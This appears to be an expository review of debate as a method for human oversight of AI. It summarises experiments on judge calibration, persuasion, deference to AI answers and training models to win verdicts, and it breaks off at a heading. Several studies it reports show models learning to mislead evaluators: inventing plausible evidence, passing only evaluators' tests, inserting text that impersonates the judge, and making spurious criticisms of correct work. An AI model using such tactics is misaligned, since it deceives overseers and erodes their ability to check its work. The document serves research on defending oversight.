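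Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident when they were most certain. When they said they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time, only slightly above their overall accuracy of 84%. On average, their final confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies.

Payment can make judges more careful. In the two-turn experiment of Parrish and colleagues, abstaining at first paid best unless a judge was at least 60% sure of an answer. Under that rule, judges who read arguments were confidently wrong more often than judges who didn't. The researchers then raised that threshold to 75%. Judges abstained about three times as often, and the arguments no longer made them more likely to be confidently wrong. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave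 about 4.9 correct answers for each wrong one, whether or not they had read the arguments.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The debate score was clearly better but still not good, since judges were right in 70% of debates and would have scored 0.21 by saying "70%" every time. They were overconfident, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

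More confident verdicts were also more often right in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Of the pooled verdicts from people who judged debates alone and people who later discussed their verdicts in groups, 61.3% were right. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 28% of the total.

Judges' average confidence was a misleading way to compare debate with consultancy. It rose more among people who heard a lone consultant (from 57% to 73%) than among people who judged a debate (from 58% to 68%), although hearing the consultant had not made judges any more accurate.

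## What leads judges to prefer the false side?

Human judges often chose the wrong answer in the debates described so far. Some of these errors are random, as when a tired judge misreads a sentence, and average out over many verdicts. Others are systematic, because something about the debate pushes most judges in the same direction.

Suppose the true side has a 60% chance of convincing each judge. The majority of 101 independent judges would then be right 98% of the time. If the false side adopts a style of argument that lowers the true side's chance to 45%, the majority would be right only 16% of the time, and adding more judges would lower that percentage further. Debaters can exploit a systematic error like this if they control its cause, but they can't exploit random errors because they can't predict which way a judge will err.

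### Changing the style of one side

Liu and colleagues looked for systematic errors by having 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. In one story, a necklace disappears during a party. One debater accuses the real thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel with large coat pockets. The judges had not read the story. The debaters could interpret its facts differently but could not invent any.

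The researchers used a language model to write a plain version of each debate, then had it rewrite one side's speeches in a style meant to appeal to a common bias. Some rewritten speeches were needlessly long, while others used specialist vocabulary, contained errors of reasoning, or kept returning to facts from the start of the debate. The researchers altered the true side as often as the false side to separate the effect of style from that of being right. This produced 68 debates, and each person judged one.

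Judges chose the altered side in 59% of the altered debates, compared with about 50% expected if style had made no difference. Liu and colleagues estimate the average shift towards the altered side at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the example of the 101 judges, a shift of 8.6 points towards the false side would lower the true side's chance of convincing each judge to 51%. The majority would then be right 61% of the time instead of 98%.

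It is not clear which styles caused the shift. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all towards the altered side, but only 72 to 76 people judged each style and none of the effects was statistically significant. Length came closest to significance, but the longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so judges who preferred them may have been responding to that reason as well as to the number of words.

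The shift also differed between the two speakers. When neither debater's style was altered, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. This fell to 50% when the researchers altered the second speaker's style, but it didn't rise when they altered the first speaker's (67%). Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the 71% is imprecise, and the altered style may have helped the first speaker by a few percentage points.

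Three features of the design limit how far the 8.6 points apply to other debates:

- **Selection.** Six AI models judged every altered debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The estimate therefore describes alterations that had already worked on a model, and the average speech in one of these styles would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works, so the average speech may not be the right comparison.
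- **Close cases.** In each story, the innocent suspect was the one whom readers of the original website had most often thought guilty. Judges were right in only about 51% of the unaltered debates, so the true side had almost no advantage for the altered style to overcome. If the true side would normally convince 80% of judges, losing 8.6 points would seldom change a majority verdict.
- **A fixed opponent.** When the researchers altered one side, they left the other side's speeches as they were. The opponent answered the content of the case but could not point out that a technical term meant nothing or that a step in the reasoning didn't follow. An opponent who could respond to the altered wording might have reduced the shift.

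The debates also cover only four stories. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about how other judges would respond to these debates, but not about how the effect would vary with other stories.

### Could judges tell?

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. They reported bias in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have made them more cautious. But because the questions came after the verdict, rejecting a debater's case may instead have made judges more likely to call that debater biased.

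Judges who identified the altered side were about as accurate as the others (52% compared with 51%). This makes sense, because the altered side was right about half the time. A judge who distrusts a manipulative style is less likely to believe a liar who uses it, but also less likely to believe an honest debater who does.

Confident and experienced judges also often preferred the false side. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. This difference is only just statistically significant and is one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Knowing about the particular bias beforehand made no difference to how often judges chose the altered side.

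What judges paid attention to may matter more. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. One judge who read an altered speech against the colonel wrote that his pockets gave "a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". The pattern did not hold in the story about a missing quarterback, where judges who relied on physical evidence were slightly less accurate than the rest, so relying on physical evidence helps only when it points to the culprit.

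### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Both differences are far larger than the change any of the altered styles produced.

Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, the true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the gap could also arise because the stories differ in difficulty. The table gives accuracy for the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, alongside the six AI models' results on the unaltered debates.

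| Story | True side spoke | People who were right | AI models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

Even if order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories were the two in which the true side spoke first. The AI models' verdicts are weak evidence against this explanation, because fewer were correct on those two stories (5 out of 12) than on the others (8 out of 12). But six models are a small sample, and what is easy for a model may not be easy for a person.

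The direction of any order effect may also depend on the judge and the format. In debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, a model judge favoured the debater who spoke second. The simplest test for human judges would be to show each debate to half of them in one order and half in the reverse order.

Even a large effect of speaking order would be less dangerous than a smaller effect of style. Whoever runs the debate can let each side speak first equally often, but doesn't control style, which the debaters choose themselves.

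### Trusting the AI's answer

A judge may also favour an answer because she knows that an AI system gave it. In most debate experiments, she hears a case for each answer without knowing which one the debaters' underlying model would give if asked directly. Someone overseeing a real system might know its original answer, and might also know that the system is usually right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants had been told that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they gave the probability that each option was correct, read an answer from GPT-4, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final probabilities. Half also received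 suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who had accepted all of its answers would have done about as well as people who spent 20 minutes checking each one.

Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them even when they were wrong, though confidence rose more for correct answers. Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many who found nothing that contradicted the model took this as support for its answer. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

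Finding no contradiction is some reason to trust an answer. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is right, and that her research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 79%. Her confidence should fall to zero when she exposes a wrong answer, so her average confidence across many wrong answers should fall to 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They may have overestimated their chances of finding a mistake, or treated evidence for part of an answer as evidence for all of it.

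Deferring to the model can also make oversight look better than it is. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual exam questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

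A judge can score well without checking any arguments by answering the questions she knows and accepting a model's answers on the rest. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers and would otherwise guess among four options, which would make her right 47.5% of the time. If the model is right on 60% of the questions she knows and 60% of those she doesn't, combining her knowledge with its answers gives 72%. That is higher than either would score alone, but she has not caught any errors on questions she couldn't already answer. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question she knows.

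The evidence that participants used this strategy is indirect. Longer conversations could be linked to more mistakes because harder questions lead to both. The link was absent for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. This fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation, since participants would rarely have known those answers themselves.

Deference to the model produces systematic errors. If every judge accepts the model's answer, they will all be wrong on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones where oversight is most needed.

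These results don't show that judges would defer in the same way during a full debate. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a single argument for each answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. The researchers did not test a debate with several turns, in which an opponent might have found the contradictory evidence that participants missed.

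### Persuasion by a single adviser

GPT-4's written answers in that experiment couldn't respond to doubts, but AI systems that argue in conversation can, and they are now very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI systems shifted their ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the other experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system by about 21 pence.

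The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems provided. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI system restricted to messages of human length, sent at human speed, made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

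Most of the shift in people's views had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again, typically ten months later. This fading wouldn't help in overseeing AI, because a judge gives her verdict immediately. But the policy questions had no correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether the AI systems moved people towards the truth or away from it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with correct answers, in subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. For some participants, it defended the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it defended the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth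 conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Some had been told the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and the others had received no feedback. In the experiments behind the "unsure" rows, participants had little confidence about the question, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the experiment behind the "confident" rows, participants had answered the question correctly with high confidence, and the adviser was always wrong.

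| Participant | Feedback | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to trust a reliable adviser more than an unreliable one only when they got feedback (without it, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Nearly half of the people in the bottom right cell gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of to follow an adviser that had been wrong every time.

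The rows without feedback are closer to overseeing an AI system on questions nobody can check. In the opening conversations of the experiment with confident participants, people without feedback accepted false answers less often than true ones (48% compared with 81%). They resisted some falsehoods but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A judge who rejects a debater's false claim in one debate may therefore be no more suspicious of that debater in the next.

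These rates may be lower among judges with more at stake. Participants received no payment for being right, and most were undergraduates. The instructions also called the AI an "advisor" without mentioning that it had an assigned side, although they warned that it might be wrong. A judge in a debate knows that one debater is defending a wrong answer.

### What an opponent could change

In all of these conversations, only the person being persuaded answered the persuader, so they are weaker evidence about debate. If both debaters are AI systems, both can produce claims quickly, so neither gains an advantage just by making more claims. The debater on the true side also has a reason to point out its opponent's inaccurate claims, including ones the judge would have missed.

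Judges' own knowledge seems to affect how easily an AI adviser can mislead them. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments to estimate the truth advantage, or how much more often the adviser succeeded when defending the correct answer than when defending a wrong one. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who began 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. In one experiment, the advantage disappeared among participants who saw only the adviser's answer, with no argument or conversation.

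One explanation is that a false case is easier to resist when someone raises good objections to it. When a judge talks with a single consultant, only the judge can raise those objections, and an unsure judge may have few. In a debate, an opponent could raise them. This would also fit Carro and colleagues' results, in which debate misled far fewer of the judges who had started out right than a single consultant did.

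But the explanation is untested, and an opponent can help only if the judge believes the objection. People who are sure of the right answer already know why the adviser is wrong, but an unsure judge would have to decide which of two AI systems to trust. Jones and colleagues suggest trying debate on factual questions like theirs, which would show whether unsure judges benefit from objections they couldn't have raised themselves.

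## What happens when models are trained to win the verdict?

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge's verdict had no effect on the debaters. In training, the verdict makes the debaters more likely to produce arguments like the ones that won. A judge who is usually right about ordinary arguments can then be wrong about most of the arguments she sees, because more and more of them are the kind she wrongly accepts.

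Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 38% are obviously wrong, and 2% are wrong but polished. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones, and 95% of the polished wrong ones. In each round of training, the developers keep only the answers she approves, and the model learns to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as the answers they kept.

| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are correct | Judge's decisions that are correct |
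|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 60% | 79% |
| 5 | 81% | 93% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 42% |
| 30 | 93% | 15% | 16% |

Training works well at first because it removes the obvious mistakes. But the judge approves polished wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so their ratio to correct answers grows by about a fifth each round. By round 20, most answers are polished but wrong. The judge's approval rises throughout, so developers without an answer key would see no reason to stop.

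Testing the judge beforehand would hardly have helped, because rejecting every polished wrong answer at the start would have raised her accuracy by only about two percentage points. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, or judge hacking when a model wins approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right.

### People judging before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on human evaluators. They used two tasks:

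- **Reading.** Llama-2-7B, a small open model, answered two-option questions from QuALITY and argued for its answers. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which option was correct, with the text in front of them.
- **Programming.** Deepseek-Coder-7B, another small open model, wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

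The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had evaluators judge the answers each model gave before and after training. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

The researchers trained the models with rewards that imitated human judgement. For reading, they tried two reward models. One learned from judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected on answers and arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors say which of two AI models gave the better response. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple test cases.

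| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares equally wrong answers. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

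The researchers also trained models on the correct answers, which made them more accurate and meant their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imitated human judgements caused the problem, since the training method could improve the models when the reward was right.

The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the faults that people look for. Before training, the reading model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and its clearer code made its mistake easier to find.

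The evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a text of several thousand words, and they used all of that time. With more time they would probably have made fewer mistakes, and the difference between the two versions of the model might have shrunk. The programming evaluators had more time, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, but their error rate still rose.

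The study's design also partly explains the programming result. Training that rewards programs for passing simple tests will tend to produce programs that pass the simple tests evaluators write. Wen and colleagues reply that this reward correlated with evaluators' ratings at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' ratings correlated with each other (0.63). The objection doesn't apply to the reading task, where both rewards came from human judgements.

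Wen and colleagues tested only two tasks, and they acknowledge that more or less capable evaluators might give different results. A replication that varied the evaluators' skill and time would show how much each protects them from being misled. The evaluators also judged one answer at a time, with nobody arguing against it, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate.

### Model judges without an opponent

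Training a debater takes more verdicts than most researchers can collect from people. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael needed about 10,000 verdicts for each of two rounds of training. At 11 minutes per verdict, the average session length in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, one round would take a person more than 1,800 hours. Most training experiments therefore use a model as the judge, often one that is smaller than the debaters or has less information.

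Model judges can be easy to exploit. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the models' own judgements of their answers as the reward. In the main experiment, a required answer format left the model little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge approved from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers more often after training, so the effect wasn't specific to one judge.

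The gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller, at 9 to 13 percentage points, when models could reason step by step. They solved most of the problems this way, so the judge had fewer wrong answers to accept. If a model is right 85% of the time, even a judge who approves everything overstates its accuracy by only 15 points. The small gap is less reassuring for scalable oversight, because developers would use the judge on questions where they don't know how often the model is right.

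In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two even smaller models against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. In the worst pairing, the judge came to accept practically every answer while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

Rewarding correct answers gave the larger of Wang's two models a gain of about five points. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even with that reward, so the judge alone can't explain its failure to improve when trained under a judge.

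Seven of the eight judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so a judge doesn't have to be weaker than a model to be fooled by it. Better judges were fooled less deeply. It is less clear what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead in capability over the model was fooled sooner. This counts against the view that a larger lead makes a judge last longer, and suggests that the judge's own quality matters more. Twelve pairings of small models aren't enough to settle the question.

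### Adding an opponent during training

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by choosing the best of several arguments, without changing the model. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters themselves. Copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, debated QuALITY questions in front of a judge that couldn't see the text. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained further on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time.

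At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from both and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, even though the reward never used the correct answers. Training made consultants more persuasive too, but it did not make the judge more accurate when judging them.

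After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the text, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters may have more reason to find evidence because an opponent's better-supported case can make an unsupported one look weak. The debaters' win rates under the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under a different judge, GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so more of what they had learned worked only on the training judge.

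Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The researchers also showed the judge two consultants' cases side by side, each written without knowledge of the other. The judge's accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% after a debate and 68% with one consultant. One-turn debates, which had no rebuttals, were as accurate as two-turn debates. Most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare the evidence for both answers. This differs from the theory of Irving and colleagues, in which a debater wins by exposing a flaw in the opponent's case.

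Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so half had to defend the wrong answer. Their experiment shows that training to win can make debates more informative, but not whether the training makes a model more likely to give the correct answer when it can choose its side.

Kenton and colleagues tested that in August 2026 with debates about mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both Alice, who solves the problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. A smaller model judged the debates and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Alice initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon overtook it. For comparison, they also trained Alice alone, with the judge reading only her solution.

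When Alice trained alone, her approval kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began inserting text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

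The model's highest accuracy was 72.6% when it was trained alone with a judge, 74.7% when it was trained through debate, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. This is a gain of only about two percentage points, and the 45% is imprecise because the researchers ran the training with correct answers only once.

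Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. On questions without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the single-player runs, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could explain part of the delay in judge hacking, though it would less easily explain the higher peak. Training Alice alone at the same slower pace would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

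### When the critic exploits the judge

An opponent can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

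Even with the limits, Bob stopped conceding when Alice was right. The researchers had told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking every solution, so he learned to do that. He often pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped. He also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question, which occasionally won some of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

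The judge's ability affected how much the debate helped. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply helped the judge and raised her accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the standard judge. But her replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against Bob, so her arguments did not improve in every respect.

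In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right decision, whether Alice was right or wrong, and Bob improved only slowly. When they rewarded Bob just for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, the model learned to do so reasonably well. It could therefore recognise many correct and incorrect solutions without being able to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from. Either problem would weaken the premise that a judge recognises a flaw once an opponent points it out.

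Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a debate experiment, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Like Kenton and colleagues, they trained models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, used a weaker model as the judge, and compared debate with training a single player. As Kenton and colleagues describe the result, the model that solved the problems became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

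Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and their Qwen3 model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly before training. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the other team limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, and both players still had a lot to learn.

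Difficulty may matter because it affects how many real mistakes a critic can find. If Alice is right 95% of the time, a critic who attacks only real errors can win at most 5% of debates before a perfect judge. Inventing errors is then almost the only way to win more often. If Alice is right 70% of the time, the same critic has six times as many real errors to expose.

But the word limits may matter as much. Kenton and colleagues saw their critic dominate on hard problems when they didn't limit how much it wrote. The two projects also used different models and retrained different amounts of each. Running both sets of problems with the same models, with and without a word limit, would show which difference matters.

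Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly selected among models' outputs as a substitute for training. Extra debate rounds reduced judge hacking, but optimising both sides worked no better than optimising one side against a fixed critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. This difference could be because selecting among a model's existing outputs never produces the tricks that a critic has to learn to answer.

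### Are comparisons harder to exploit?

Kenton and colleagues showed their model judge two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when it judged whether a single solution was correct, even though seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one could help a judge notice the mistake.

The researchers say the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When both solutions are right or both are wrong, the winner must depend on something else, such as style, and training rewards the model for that difference. The experiment was preliminary and covered one kind of problem, without the usual split between training and test problems. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that pairwise judgements are a safer reward just because people agree more when making them.

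Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to please a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers improved quickly on its training problems but did worse on new ones. The model trained on a judge's approval lost less of its reward on new problems. One explanation they offer is that a judge's weaknesses are similar from problem to problem, while the mathematics differs. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could then affect a model's answers to many others.

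### Can model judges stand in for people?

The effect of training models to win the verdict depends partly on what the model judge is for. A judge that replaces a human overseer should be as accurate as possible, while one that predicts what a person would decide should make the same mistakes as that person. A model that is more accurate than people may be a good replacement for them, but it will miss some of the ways a debater could fool them.

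Carro and colleagues also had models judge their debates about little-known technologies, which had raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The results for five commercial models are below. The researchers tested each model without an assigned belief and with instructions to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the cases and false in the rest. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

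| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned beliefs, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Three smaller open models also became less accurate after debate when they had no assigned beliefs. Only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

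The study's results support a narrower conclusion than its title, which says that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. The commercial models without assigned beliefs were already right at least 84% of the time, while about half of the human judges started with a false general belief. The models therefore had much less room to improve, and more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

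Assigning beliefs brings the starting points closer together, but a model may then keep giving the false answer because it was instructed to believe it, not because the debate failed to persuade it. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while people with a false belief went from 20% to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people, rising from 4% to 20%. Because models differ this much, a result from one model judge is a poor guide to how people would respond.

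*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one reason why some model judges benefit from debate and others don't. In its experiments, debate reliably helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues' debaters may have added little useful information for model judges that could already answer most of the questions correctly, but this doesn't explain why some of the weaker models lost accuracy.

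Rahman and colleagues' results seem to favour model judges that are given personas based on people's demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for model judges without personas. The researchers conclude that persona-based judges may be useful for supervising advanced AI systems.

These judges may be better than people at checking claims about COVID-19, because their original training data could have included a great deal about it. But a persona meant to imitate a person with mistaken beliefs should make that person's mistakes, so the extra eight points of accuracy suggest that the imitation was incomplete. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that personas and people were interchangeable as judges, because each could be wrong about a different 30% of claims.

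For training, it matters most whether model judges and people share the errors that debaters can exploit. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that some errors carry over from model judges to people, because their models learned to mislead evaluators by satisfying an imitation of human judgement, without ever being rewarded by the evaluators directly. Other errors may not carry over. People would probably notice a solution that impersonates the judge, as Alice's did, but they may have weaknesses that no model judge would reveal.

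### Debate training with human judges

None of these experiments trained a debater directly on people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues measured how training affects human evaluators, but no opponent argued against the trained model. The human judges in the studies by Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues heard both sides, but their verdicts weren't used to train the debaters. These studies leave open whether an opponent still protects people once both debaters have been trained to win their approval.

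Researchers could repeat Wen and colleagues' reading task with a critic that trains alongside the model. A reward predictor could supply most of the verdicts during training, so the researchers would need people mainly to train the predictor and to judge answers before and after the model's training. If evaluators accepted no more wrong answers after training than before, the critic would have protected them. The researchers would also have to count the correct answers that evaluators rejected, because a critic can win by making correct answers look wrong.

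Such an experiment would need fresh human verdicts during training as well. Debaters may learn to exploit mistakes that only the predictor makes, and new verdicts would help to correct the predictor. But people can change over thousands of debates, whereas the model judges in these experiments stayed fixed. A person might learn to recognise a trick after seeing it fail several times, but only if she finds out that it was a trick, and on the questions debate is meant for, there may be nobody who can tell her.

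## Which judging arrangements make verdicts more reliable?

Having several people judge each debate and accepting the majority's verdict can protect against a single judge's mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven such judges, the majority is right 71% of the time.

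Majority voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right 42.5% of the time. Judges who make all the same errors always vote together, so a panel of them is exactly as accurate as one judge.

Most panels would fall between complete independence and complete agreement. Suppose 60% of questions are ordinary, and each judge gets 80% of them right. The other 40% involve a common misconception, and each judge gets 30% of those right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

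| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority of 3 | 90% | 22% | 62% |
| Majority of 101 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 60% |

A panel of three judges improves on a single judge's accuracy by only half as much as it would if the judges' errors were fully independent. A panel of 101 is no more accurate overall than a single judge, because it is almost always right on ordinary questions and almost always wrong on misleading ones.

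Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries of human judges oversee AI debates. He argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps when its members have different blind spots. He warns that voting can amplify an error the jurors share. In the example above, a debater who could turn every question into a misleading one would beat a single judge 70% of the time and a jury of three 78% of the time.

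### Panels of people

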